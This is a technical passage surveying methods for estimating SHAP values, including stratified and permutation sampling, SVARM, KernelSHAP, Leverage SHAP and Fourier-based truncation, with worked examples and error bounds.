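Some of the noise comes from chance differences in where a feature lands in the sampled orderings. Stratified sampling removes that part by fixing how many samples come from each coalition size. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, so it is the plain average of the mean contributions at sizes 0 to n − 1. For feature 1 of the coin model:

| Coalition size | Contributions of feature 1 | Mean |
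|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 (to {2}), 4 (to {3}) | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |

The total variance of 9 splits into 6 between the sizes and 3 within them. Sampling each size equally often leaves only the 3.

An estimator can sample one ordering and also use its rotations, so that every feature takes every position once. It still saves model evaluations by adding features one at a time along each ordering. In the three-feature example, the orderings 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2 give features 1, 2 and 3 average contributions of 6, 6 and 0. Starting from 3, 2, 1 gives 8, 4 and 0. The exact value for feature 1 is 7, so its error is always 1, compared with a standard error of 1.73 for three independent orderings.

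Using the same number of samples for every coalition size is not always best, since sizes with more varied contributions need more samples. Maleki and colleagues consider games in which v(S) lies between two fixed multiples of the size of S. Contributions can then vary more in larger coalitions, so they allocate samples to size k in proportion to (k + 1)^(2/3). *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that stratified sampling with a suitable allocation never has a higher variance than permutation sampling. But this result compares the methods at equal numbers of sampled contributions, not equal numbers of evaluations. Sampling a single contribution to a coalition of a chosen size takes two evaluations and improves the estimate for one feature, while a walk along an ordering yields about one contribution per evaluation.

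### Using every evaluation for every feature

Permutation sampling uses each v(S) for at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) identifies this limited reuse as the reason the method needs an extra factor of n evaluations. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposed maximum sample reuse, in which every evaluation updates the estimates of all players. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) notes that no estimator built from sampled marginal contributions can do this.

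The SHAP value of feature i is the average value of coalitions with the feature, v(S ∪ {i}), minus the average value of coalitions without it, v(S). Both averages use the usual Shapley weights.

| Feature | Average with the feature | Average without it | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The value of {1,3} now counts towards the "with" averages of features 1 and 3 and the "without" average of feature 2.

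Simple averages over coalitions drawn from a single distribution cannot give both the "with" and "without" averages the correct weights. For the "with" averages, the probability of drawing each coalition of size s must be proportional to 1/(s × C(n,s)), where C(n,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the "without" averages, it must be proportional to 1/((n − s) × C(n,s)). The Banzhaf value avoids this conflict because it weights all coalitions equally, which is why *Data Banzhaf* could use one sample for all its averages.

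*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVARM (Shapley Value Approximation without Requesting Marginals), an algorithm that alternates between two sampling distributions. The first picks size s with probability 1/(s × H_n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, then draws a random coalition of that size and updates every member's "with" average, the mean value of sampled coalitions that include it. The second picks size s with probability 1/((n − s) × H_n), draws a random coalition of that size and updates the "without" average of every feature outside it. With 100 features, H_n is 5.19 and each draw updates about 19 features on average.

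SVARM first spends 2n evaluations to give every average a starting value. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that its estimates are unbiased and that after M evaluations in total

variance of φ̂_i ≤ [2H_n / (M − 2n)] × (σ_i⁺² + σ_i⁻²)

Here σ_i⁺² and σ_i⁻² are the variances of coalition values with and without feature i. With the same number of evaluations, permutation sampling can draw only M/n orderings, so its variance is about (n/M) × σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of the marginal contributions. For 100 features, the factor falls from 100 with permutation sampling to 10.4.

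Whether this is a gain depends on the variances it multiplies. Feature 3 of the coin model is a null player, so permutation sampling gives it exactly 0 every time, and σ_3² is 0. SVARM estimates two averages, both equal to 5, from different random coalitions, so their errors do not cancel. The variances σ_3⁺² and σ_3⁻² are both about 26.

The effect can be severe in larger games. Suppose 100 features each add exactly 0.01 to any coalition. Sampling one ordering takes 100 evaluations and gives all the SHAP values exactly. After 100,000 evaluations, SVARM's bound still allows a standard error of 0.004 on a SHAP value of 0.01, because coalition values range from 0 to 1 depending on coalition size.

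A different kind of reuse estimator draws coalitions from one distribution and corrects for this by weighting each v(S). Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain that its variance depends on the squares of the coalition values, which are usually much larger than the squared differences between the values of neighbouring coalitions. Adding a large constant to every v(S) makes its estimates noisier, even though the SHAP values don't change.

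An earlier method, the group-testing estimator of Jia and colleagues, uses shared coalitions to estimate the differences between players' Shapley values. Its proved bound on the number of evaluations grows with n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. But a coalition gives information about the difference between two players only if it contains exactly one of them. Wang and Jia calculate that the share of such coalitions shrinks like 1/log n and is about 19% for 100 players. They report that several studies found no observable advantage over permutation sampling, and attribute this to the lower variance of sampling marginal contributions directly when n is small.

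Stratified SVARM groups coalitions by size and keeps a separate "with" and "without" average for every feature at each size, so one evaluation updates the estimates for all n features. In the game where each feature adds 0.01, all coalitions of one size have the same value and the noise disappears. Because equal-sized coalitions tend to have similar values in other games too, the grouping removes much of the noise that reusing evaluations adds. The method needs memory that grows with n², and its starting phase takes on the order of n log n evaluations.

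Kolpaczki and colleagues compared the methods on explanations of a language model's sentiment scores, an image classifier and an income classifier, each with 14 features so that exact values were available. A version of Stratified SVARM that never draws the same coalition twice was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, which uses regression. Both were much more accurate than the other methods, including permutation sampling. Plain SVARM was rarely as accurate as its stratified version. Because 14 features give only 16,384 coalitions, these tests provide little evidence about how the methods perform on models with thousands of inputs.

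### Stopping an ordering early

Truncation saves evaluations by stopping an ordering once the value of the current coalition is within a tolerance τ of the value of the full feature set. The remaining features in that ordering are credited with zero. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) attributes the combination of truncation and permutation sampling to Ghorbani and Zou, who worked on data valuation, where the players are training examples and evaluating v(S) means training a model on S.

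Truncation suits data valuation because an extra example adds little once the training set is large. In the model of Tamine and colleagues, a dataset's marginal contribution to k other datasets shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) proposes δ-Shapley, a value that uses only small coalitions and performed as well as the Shapley value in practice.

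Features of a prediction don't always behave this way, as the interaction in the coin model shows. A coalition can also match the full prediction by coincidence. Suppose three features always add 10, 5 and −5, so these are also their SHAP values. Feature 1 alone then matches the total of 10. Even with τ = 0, a truncated program stops after feature 1 whenever it comes first, which happens in a third of the orderings, and assigns zero to the other two features. Its estimates converge to 10, 3.33 and −3.33, which still add up to 10.

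If adding a feature never lowers a coalition's value, each skipped contribution lies between 0 and τ. Truncation can then only underestimate a SHAP value, by at most τ times the probability that the program skips the feature. Without that condition, skipped contributions can be large and cancel each other, as the 5 and −5 do. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to truncated samples, but it bounds how far their mean is likely to be from the biased expected value. Drawing more orderings does not move that expected value closer to the true SHAP value.

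## Estimating all features at once by weighted regression

Regression also uses every evaluated coalition to estimate the SHAP values of all n features, but it avoids much of the noise that such reuse often adds. It treats these values as the coefficients of a linear model, so the noise depends mainly on how far the game departs from that model.

### The closest additive game

In an additive game, each feature has a fixed amount x_i and a coalition is worth the sum of its members' amounts. Few games are additive, but one can look for the additive game that comes closest. Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau showed in 1988 that the Shapley values solve a problem of this kind. They are the amounts x_1, …, x_n that minimise

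the sum, over all coalitions S except the empty and the full one, of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − (the sum of x_i over the members of S) ]²

among all choices whose total equals the value of the full coalition minus v(∅). The weight of a coalition of size s is

w(s) = 1 / [ C(n,s) × s × (n − s) ]

With three features, w(1) and w(2) are both 1/6, so an unweighted fit is enough for the coin model. The exact SHAP values fit its six coalitions better than the attributions 4, 8 and 0 from the single ordering 1, 2, 3.

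| Coalition | v(S) | Sum of 7, 5, 0 | Gap | Sum of 4, 8, 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 7 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| {2} | 2 | 5 | −3 | 8 | −6 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 7 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 5 | −3 | 8 | −6 |
| Weighted sum of squared gaps | | | 6 | | 12 |

In larger games, the weights vary by many orders of magnitude. With 100 features, a coalition of one feature has weight 1/9,900, while a coalition of 50 has weight 4 × 10^-33 because there are about 10^29 coalitions of that size.

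Lundberg and Lee state the result without a separate constraint. They include the empty and full coalitions in the sum. For these two, s × (n − s) is 0, so the weight is infinite and forces an exact fit, just as the constraint does. Their proof was incomplete. Van Batenburg gives a full proof, which uses the two exact fits to eliminate the intercept and the last coefficient, leaving an ordinary regression with n − 1 unknowns.

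### KernelSHAP

The exact regression saves nothing, since it needs the value of every coalition. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on it, fits the same linear model to a sample:

1. Evaluate the empty and the full coalition.
2. Draw a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s × (n − s)), then a random coalition of that size. Repeat M times and evaluate each coalition.
3. Find the x_1, …, x_n that best fit the sampled values and add up to the required total.

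The program samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights w, so every sampled coalition counts equally in the fit in step 3. The estimated values always add up to the correct total, but the individual values may be wrong. For example, if the program draws {1}, {2} and {3} from the coin game, it looks for three numbers close to 4, 2 and 0 that add up to 12. The best fit raises each by 2, which gives 6, 4 and 2, so the irrelevant third coin gets a nonzero score.

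Two refinements greatly improve the basic algorithm. The first is paired sampling, which also evaluates the complement of every sampled coalition. Because the fitted amounts must add up to a fixed total, subtracting the complement's value from that total gives a second estimate of the coalition's sum. In the coin game, {1} gives an estimate of 4 for x_1, while {2,3} is worth 2 and gives 12 − 2 = 10. The regression averages these to 7. The pair {2} and {1,3} gives 2 and 8 for x_2, which average to 5. These four coalitions recover the exact SHAP values, in line with Mayer and Wüthrich's theorem that paired regression is exact for games with only pairwise interactions.

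The other refinement is sampling without replacement. Independent sampling can draw the same coalition repeatedly, so it may still be inaccurate after 2^n draws, when enumerating all of them would have given the exact answer. The SHAP library avoids this by evaluating all coalitions of a given size whenever the budget allows. This matters when n is small. On a dataset with four features and a budget of 40 evaluations, Musco and Witter measured a mean relative squared error of 0.03 for basic KernelSHAP, while the library's version was exact up to rounding.

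### Removing the constraint

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. They favour terms with large weights in the sum, but there is no proof that those terms are the most useful to evaluate. Musco and Witter derive better-justified probabilities by first turning the problem into an ordinary regression.

Let α be the equal share, the total divided by n. Any candidate with the right total gives each feature α plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to 0. Solving for the deviations removes the constraint. The matrix Z has one row per coalition s, with √w(s) in the columns of its members and 0 elsewhere. The matrix P subtracts the average from each of n numbers so that they add up to 0, and A = ZP is the matrix of the unconstrained problem.

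The matrix A satisfies AᵀA = P/n. The ith diagonal entry of ZᵀZ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain feature i, and the (i, j) off-diagonal entry is the total weight of those that contain both i and j. The difference between them is the weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. Coalitions of each size from 1 to n − 1 contribute exactly 1/(n(n − 1)) to this difference, so it equals 1/n. ZᵀZ is therefore 1/n times the identity matrix plus the same constant in every entry, and P removes the constant.

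The matrix that a regression normally has to invert is thus as simple as possible, and the solution has a closed form:

φ_i = α + the sum, over the same coalitions S, of w(|S|) × c_i(S) × v(S)

where c_i(S) is n − |S| if S contains i and −|S| if it does not. For feature 1 of the coin game, the six coalitions in the order of the table give (8 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 4 − 4)/6 = 3, and 4 + 3 = 7. The formula also proves the result of 1988. The product w(s) × (n − s) equals 1/(s × C(n,s)), and w(s) × s equals 1/((n − s) × C(n,s)). These are the Shapley weights for the average with the feature and the average without it, and α supplies the terms for the full and empty coalitions.

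### Leverage scores

The leverage score of an observation in a regression measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the observation itself. An observation with a high score carries information that few others can replace. Sampling in proportion to leverage scores is a standard way to solve a huge regression from a few observations, but computing the scores usually requires going through all the observations, and here there are 2^n − 2.

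The identity AᵀA = P/n removes this obstacle. It makes the leverage score of a coalition of size s equal to w(s) × s × (n − s) = 1/C(n,s), so the scores of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1. A program can therefore sample in proportion to leverage by drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. Leverage SHAP is based on this sampling scheme. Like the Shapley formula, it gives every size the same total weight, whereas KernelSHAP concentrates on very small and very large coalitions. With 100 features, coalitions with one or 99 members make up 19.5% of KernelSHAP's samples and 2% of Leverage SHAP's.

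Leverage SHAP also pairs each coalition with its complement and samples without replacement. It includes each pair independently, with a probability that depends only on the sizes of its coalitions, and divides the pair's weight by that probability. There are too many pairs to make a separate random draw for each, so the program first draws how many coalitions of each size to include and then picks that many at random.

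### What the guarantee covers

Musco and Witter prove that, with a number of evaluations of order

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

Leverage SHAP returns attributions with the right total. With probability 1 − δ, their weighted sum of squared gaps is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. This guarantee requires at most a constant times n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) model evaluations. The first term covers drawing enough varied coalitions to determine every coefficient, and the second covers averaging out the gaps that remain even for the best additive game. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the terms are 760 and 20,000, before multiplying by the constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

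A good fit is not what users want, but here it implies accurate attributions. Because AᵀA = P/n, the squared error of any candidate with the right total is exactly n times its excess over the smallest possible sum. In the coin game, the attributions 4, 8 and 0 have a weighted sum of 12 instead of 6, and 3 × 6 = 18 is indeed their squared distance from 7, 5 and 0. The guarantee then becomes

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖²

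where φ̃ is the estimate, φ the true SHAP values and ‖·‖² the sum of squares. The number γ is the smallest weighted sum of squared gaps divided by ‖Aφ‖², a measure of how unequal the SHAP values are. An additive game has γ = 0. The coin game has γ = 6/8.67 = 0.69, all of it due to the interaction between the two coins.

γ measures how far the game is from additive, relative to the spread of its SHAP values. If all features have nearly equal SHAP values, γ can be very large even when the interactions are modest, and if the SHAP values are exactly equal, γ is undefined. Computing γ requires evaluating all 2^n coalitions, so users cannot check it for a large model. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40, and γ was below 1 in at least three quarters of the explained predictions. Musco and Witter also constructed games with chosen values of γ and found that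 the errors of both KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP grew with it, which suggests that the dependence is not just a by-product of the proof.

For a model that outputs a probability, the error can be bounded without γ. No gap from the equal-share fit exceeds 1, so the smallest weighted sum is at most about (2 log n)/n, and the squared error is at most about 2ε log n. Keeping the length of the error vector below a fixed value then takes on the order of n log n evaluations, compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. However, this guarantee depends more heavily on the failure probability δ. The number of evaluations it requires grows in proportion to 1/δ, rather than log(1/δ) as in permutation sampling.

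### The comparison on eight datasets

Musco and Witter trained boosted tree models on eight datasets from the SHAP library, the largest with 101 features, because TreeSHAP gives exact values for trees. Each method used ten model evaluations per feature. They measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and exact SHAP values, divided by the sum of squares of the exact values, and averaged it over 100 runs.

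| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | Library's KernelSHAP | Library's permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.0326 | 5 × 10^-9 | 0.00557 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| California | 0.0300 | 0.00301 | 0.00131 | 0.000249 |
| Diabetes | 0.0592 | 0.00791 | 0.00853 | 0.00227 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0132 | 0.00416 |
| Correlated | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0119 | 0.00662 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.00507 | 0.00529 | 0.00257 |
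| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.00713 | 0.00569 | 0.00505 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0291 | 0.0139 |

Across these datasets and a range of budgets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the library's KernelSHAP. On Communities, the error fell from 0.0231 to 0.0139. The square roots of these values show that the typical error vector shrank from about 15% to 12% of the length of the SHAP vector. This improvement is useful but modest, and users would still have to be careful with small attributions.

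On California, the error fell twelvefold, from 0.00301 to 0.000249, but part of this gain reflects the library's implementation. KernelSHAP with only paired sampling added had an error of 0.000688, so changing the sampling probabilities and avoiding repeats together reduced the error less than threefold.

Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement matters more than the choice of sampling probabilities. Without pairing, Leverage SHAP's error on the Communities dataset rose from 0.0139 to 0.0672, almost three times the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. In Musco and Witter's tests across sample sizes, pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more in every setting. Sampling without replacement typically halved the error when there were few features but made little difference when there were many.

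The models in this test had trees of depth four. Each path through such a tree uses at most four features, so the games have no interactions among more than four features. This suits paired regression, which removes pairwise interactions completely. The results provide little evidence about neural networks in which dozens of inputs interact. The theorem also does not quite cover the released program, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. A version that draws the number at random performed about equally well.

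Musco and Witter also added random noise to each v(S). Such noise arises when a program estimates the marginal value function from a limited set of reference inputs. Leverage SHAP still performed best at low and moderate noise levels, but the library's KernelSHAP was sometimes slightly better at the highest levels.

### A bound for KernelSHAP itself

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proved finite-sample error bound for KernelSHAP, eight years after the method was published. The theorem covers any sampling probabilities, with or without replacement, and shows how they affect the error.

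The central quantity is the ratio of a coalition's leverage score to the probability of drawing it. Call this its noise factor. To make the error vector shorter than ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to evaluate a number of coalitions of order

G/(δε²) + η log(n/δ)

Here η is the largest noise factor, and G is n times the weighted sum of squared gaps, with each gap also multiplied by its coalition's noise factor. The error ε is absolute, unlike in Musco and Witter's theorem.

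Rare coalitions have high noise factors because each one in the sample represents many others. The table below compares the main sampling schemes for 100 features. Its last row uses the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, which Chen and colleagues propose as a compromise.

| Sampling scheme | Probability of size s is proportional to | Samples with 1 or 99 features | Noise factor, 1 feature | Noise factor, 50 features |
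|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1/(s(n − s)) | 19.5% | 10 | 259 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 2.0% | 99 | 99 |
| Geometric mean | 1/√(s(n − s)) | 7.1% | 28 | 142 |

KernelSHAP's largest factor grows like n log n and Leverage SHAP's like n, so KernelSHAP's bound is worse by at most a factor of order log n. If the game departs from additivity only in very small or very large coalitions, where KernelSHAP samples heavily, its bound can be better by a factor of order n/log n. Chen and colleagues built such a game, and KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities outperformed leverage scores on it.

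The order was reversed in tests on tree models for eight real tabular datasets, where leverage scores were slightly more accurate than the geometric mean and clearly more accurate than KernelSHAP's probabilities. Whether neural networks produce games that favour KernelSHAP is an open question.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on two image collections, MNIST with 784 pixel values per image and CIFAR-10 with 3,072. A naive implementation of Leverage SHAP fails at such sizes because the number of coalitions with half of the 3,072 features is about 10^923, far beyond the largest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent. Their program avoids computing these numbers and approximates the random number of coalitions to sample at each size.

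The model was again a tree model, so exact values were available, and the test covered ten images from each collection. Regression was faster and more accurate than estimators that average the closed formula directly, and its advantage grew with the number of features. It was also more accurate than the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. However, after 100,000 samples on MNIST, the library's version ranked the pixels in very nearly the correct order despite its less accurate values, possibly because it evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions first.

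Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a user cannot work out from the bound how many evaluations a given model needs, because the bound depends on G, which depends on the values of all coalitions. Since the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, they suggest a heuristic that uses an estimate from a large sample in place of the truth when judging the error of an estimate from a much smaller sample.

### What each estimator subtracts

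Covert and Lee proposed unbiased KernelSHAP, a variant that is correct on average for any sample size. It draws coalitions and averages the terms of the closed formula for φ_i, dividing each by the probability of drawing its coalition, without fitting a regression. KernelSHAP itself has a small bias in finite samples because it divides one random quantity by another that depends on it.

The unbiased estimator is noisy. In the coin game, a single draw of {1,2} gives the estimates 16, 16 and −20. They add up to 12, and averaging over all six coalitions gives 7, 5 and 0, but individual draws are far off. The noise comes from the size of v(S) itself, so it occurs even in an additive game. Once the sample determines all the coefficients, regression recovers an additive game exactly.

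One can reduce the noise by subtracting from v(S) a simpler game whose Shapley values are known, estimating what remains and adding the known values back. Chen and colleagues subtract a constant amount for each member of the coalition, which does not change the estimates on average. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, show that any function of the coalition's size will do, because such a game gives all features the same Shapley value. For the coin game, the expected squared error after M independent draws is the following number divided by M:

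| Subtracted from v(S) | Squared error × M |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unbiased KernelSHAP) | 158 |
| The average of v(S), which is 4 | 62 |
| The equal share, 4 for each member | 62 |
| The average of v(S) for that coalition's size | 38 |
| The closest additive game, with amounts 7, 5 and 0 | 36 |

A direct program can't reach the error in the last row because it would need the SHAP values in advance. KernelSHAP doesn't need them, yet its error approaches this level as the sample grows. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. They show that the leading part of the error is the same as if the program had subtracted some simpler game, which they call a working surrogate. For regression, the surrogate is the closest additive game. For Stratified SVARM, which averages coalitions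 by size and membership, it is a game built from those averages.

A formula for the leading error is useful only if the rest of the error is small at realistic sample sizes. Liu and colleagues prove that a sample of order n log⁴ n is enough for the rest to be small in KernelSHAP, and one of order n log² n in Leverage SHAP. For 100 features, these are about 45,000 and 2,100, though the unspecified constants could change both considerably. The results hold if v is bounded, the leading error has its usual size and the regression includes a small penalty to keep it solvable. Samples of these sizes are enough for the formula to be trusted, but not necessarily for the SHAP values to be accurate. Liu and colleagues also use the formula to design a new estimator, which uses some of its evaluations for a pilot sample and then chooses both the sampling probabilities and the surrogate to make the leading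 error small.

Subtraction also explains when pairing helps. In a game with only pairwise interactions, a coalition and its complement have the same gap from the closest additive game. They enter the formula with opposite signs, so their gaps cancel and paired regression has no error. In the coin game, for example, the gaps of {1} and {2,3} are both −3. Pairing doesn't help in a game with three interchangeable features where any one or two are worth 1 and all three are worth 2. The gaps there are 1/3 for single features and −1/3 for pairs, so after the sign change the complement repeats the first coalition's error. Pairing each ordering with its reverse doesn't help in this game either.

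Li and colleagues give an exact condition for when pairing helps unbiased KernelSHAP. Pairing always helps if v(S) never changes sign, because the product of v(S) and the value of the complement is then positive or zero on average. If v(S) does change sign, pairing can hurt. In the coin game, pairing reduces the 158 in the table to 100. But if the program already subtracts the average of v(S), pairing raises the 62 to 100, because any constant cancels within each pair and subtracting the average no longer helps.

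### Very large numbers of players

Regression solves a system of n equations, which requires storing n² numbers. With 3,072 features, this takes about 75 megabytes, which is manageable. Data valuation with a million training examples would take 8 terabytes, so Li and colleagues look for the best estimator that stores only a few numbers per player.

Li and colleagues also improve the worst-case guarantee. Earlier proofs bounded each feature's error separately and added up the n chances of failure, which introduces a factor of log n. Li and colleagues bound the length of the whole error vector at once, so the number of evaluations needed is of order (n/ε²) × log(1/δ), provided that the program draws sizes s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). They prove that only these probabilities minimise this bound. The probabilities are the same as the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues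 derived.

Suppose a model with 100 features outputs a probability, and the error vector must be shorter than 0.05 with a failure probability of 5%. Subtracting 1/2 from every v(S) keeps the values between −1/2 and 1/2, and the new bound then requires 1.2 million evaluations. Permutation sampling requires 66 million when Hoeffding's inequality is applied to the sampled orderings feature by feature. Both figures are for the worst possible game, and a typical one needs far fewer evaluations.

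Adalina, the algorithm that gives the paper its title, also estimates the constant to subtract. The best constant is the average of v(S) under the algorithm's sampling probabilities, so Adalina can estimate it from the same evaluations. It keeps running averages of three quantities and combines them at the end. Its expected squared error exceeds the error with the best constant by a term that shrinks like 1/M² and soon becomes negligible.

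However, subtracting a constant is not the best choice for estimating SHAP values. In tests on twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina performed well for other ways of weighting coalitions, such as the Banzhaf value. For Shapley values, unbiased KernelSHAP with the equal share subtracted was sometimes much more accurate than Adalina. This is plausible for any model whose output rises steadily as more features become known, because subtracting a fixed amount per known feature accounts for that trend and subtracting a constant does not. Li and colleagues suggest learning a function of coalition size instead. In the coin game, that would lower the 62 to 38.

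### Solving the regression in small batches

*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the regression but solves it step by step. Each step draws a small batch of coalitions, fits a correction to it, and mixes that correction with the current estimate. A penalty on large corrections stabilises the updates, and the estimates always sum to the correct total. The method stops when the estimates settle. The same weighted objective can also train a neural network to output SHAP values directly.

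In the reported tests, explaining one prediction of a credit model took 0.52 seconds, compared with 3.11 for KernelSHAP, and the time fell by between a third and three quarters on three other datasets. The estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with KernelSHAP's. These correlations do not measure accuracy, because KernelSHAP is itself an approximation and correlation ignores errors that shift or rescale all attributions together.

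The theory is weaker than that of Leverage SHAP. Fan and colleagues prove that the iteration converges at a steady rate as the batch size goes to infinity. However, the penalty pulls the limit away from the exact Shapley values and towards equal shares, so a null player would receive some credit.

The other SIM-Shapley theorem bounds the variance of each estimate by (1 − t)² times that of KernelSHAP on one batch, where t is the weight of the old estimate. This bound cannot hold in general. If the penalty is close to zero, the correction can cancel the old estimate completely, so each step returns the KernelSHAP solution for its own batch, with the full variance. The proof assumes that the dependence between successive steps does not break the bound, but in this case it does. SIM-Shapley may still be a good choice when speed matters most, but its accuracy is supported by experiments, not by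 a proved bound.

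## Truncated expansions and low-rank models

Sampling and regression methods must evaluate new coalitions for every input they explain. An alternative is to replace the model once with a simpler function and compute that function's exact SHAP values for as many inputs as needed. These attributions contain no sampling noise, but they have error because the two functions differ. For some inputs, this error can be far larger than the average difference between the functions suggests.

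### Sharing each term equally

The coin model's terms, x1, x2 and x1x2, are orthonormal. Over random coins, each averages 0, has an average square of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. With n coins there are 2^n such terms, one for each subset of the coins, counting the constant 1 for the empty subset. Every function of the coins is a weighted sum of them.

Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, extends this construction, under the name Fourier-SHAP, to independent features with any finite number of values. A feature with m values gets the constant function 1 and m − 1 other functions that average 0. For a medical condition that 10% of patients have, the one non-constant function equals 3 for patients with the condition and −1/3 for everyone else. Each term Ψ_k is a product of one function per feature, and its order d(k) is the number of features whose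 function is not the constant. The model is the sum of c_k Ψ_k(x) over all terms, where c_k is the average of the product of the model's output and Ψ_k.

Morales proves that the SHAP value of feature i at the input x is

φ_i(x) = the sum, over all terms k that involve feature i, of c_k Ψ_k(x) / d(k)

A term averages to 0 until the last of its d(k) features joins the coalition. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so they share the term equally, as features 1 and 2 share 6x1x2. For the coin model, the formula again gives 7, 5 and 0. Merging all terms that involve the same features gives the formula for FANOVA Gaussian processes. The new part of Morales's theorem is a bound on the error from leaving terms out.

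### The error at a single input

The formula saves no computation if it has 2^n terms, so a practical method keeps only a few of them. If we drop the term 6x1x2 from the coin model, the SHAP values become 4, 2 and 0. They add up to 6, the truncated model's prediction, but the first two are each 3 lower than in the full model.

Let r be the dropped part of the model and ‖r‖ its root-mean-square size over random inputs. Because the terms are orthonormal, ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients of the dropped terms. Morales's bound is

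|error in φ_i(x)| ≤ W_i(x) × ‖r‖

where W_i(x)² is the sum of Ψ_k(x)²/d(k)² over the dropped terms that involve feature i. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For the coins, ‖r‖ = 6. If the analyst keeps only x1 and x2, the dropped terms that involve feature 1 are x1x2, x1x3 and x1x2x3. Then W² = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.61 and the bound is 0.78 × 6 = 4.7, compared with a true error of 3. The bound is too high because x1x3 and x1x2x3 count towards W even though their coefficients are 0. Treating them as kept terms would lower the bound to exactly 3, but with a large model nobody knows in advance which coefficients are 0.

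The constant W grows quickly with the number of features n, and is roughly 2^((n+1)/2)/n for large n. With 20 uniform binary features and all terms above order 3 dropped, 524,097 dropped terms involve any given feature, and W is about 74. A truncation with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 then has an error bound of 0.74, which is almost useless for a model that outputs a probability.

This exponential growth with n is unavoidable for any guarantee that covers every input and uses only ‖r‖. Consider a model that outputs 1 for one of the 2^20 inputs and 0 for all the others. Its root-mean-square size is about 0.001, and the terms up to order 3 capture almost none of it. At the exceptional input, each of the 20 features has a SHAP value of about 0.05, while the truncated model gives almost 0. The bound there is 0.073, only about 50% above the actual error.

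The constants are also larger for unusual inputs. A three-way term built from three conditions that each affect 10% of patients equals 27 for a patient who has all three, compared with 1 for a uniform binary term. These may be the patients whose predictions a doctor most wants explained.

### The error on average

Averaged over inputs, the error is much smaller. Suppose we keep all terms up to order D. The error in φ_i(x) is the sum of c_k Ψ_k(x)/d(k) over the dropped terms that involve feature i. When we square this sum and average over inputs, the products of different terms vanish because the terms are orthonormal, which leaves

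average squared error = the sum of c_k²/d(k)² ≤ ‖r‖²/(D+1)²

The inequality holds because every dropped term has order at least D + 1. The root-mean-square error of each SHAP value is therefore at most ‖r‖/(D+1), however many features there are. In the coin model with D = 1, this bound is 6/2 = 3, which equals the actual error at every input because x1x2 is always 1 or −1. For D = 3 and uniform binary features, the two constants compare as follows.

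| Features | Constant for any single input | Constant for the average over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 74 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1,570 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 37,600 | 0.25 |

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of inputs can have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square limit, or 2.5‖r‖ when D = 3. The limit assumes that the analyst keeps every term up to order D. For D = 3, that is 1,351 terms with 20 features and 166,751 with 100. If the analyst keeps only some of these terms, the lowest order among the dropped terms replaces D + 1 in the limit. The inputs must also come from the distribution with independent features, which real data rarely follow.

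Averaging over models helps in the same way. A neural network with random weights behaves more like a draw from a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. If the expansion suits the process, the coefficients c_k are independent random numbers with variances s_k. Morales bounds the expected truncation error by W times the square root of the total dropped variance. For a network of finite width, the bound adds the distance between the network's distribution and its limit to that square root. This bound still contains the exponential constant, but the limiting case doesn't need it because independent coefficients tend to cancel. For uniform binary features, the root-mean-square error in that case is at most the square root of the total dropped variance, divided by D + 1. But the classical limit describes networks with random weights, before training.

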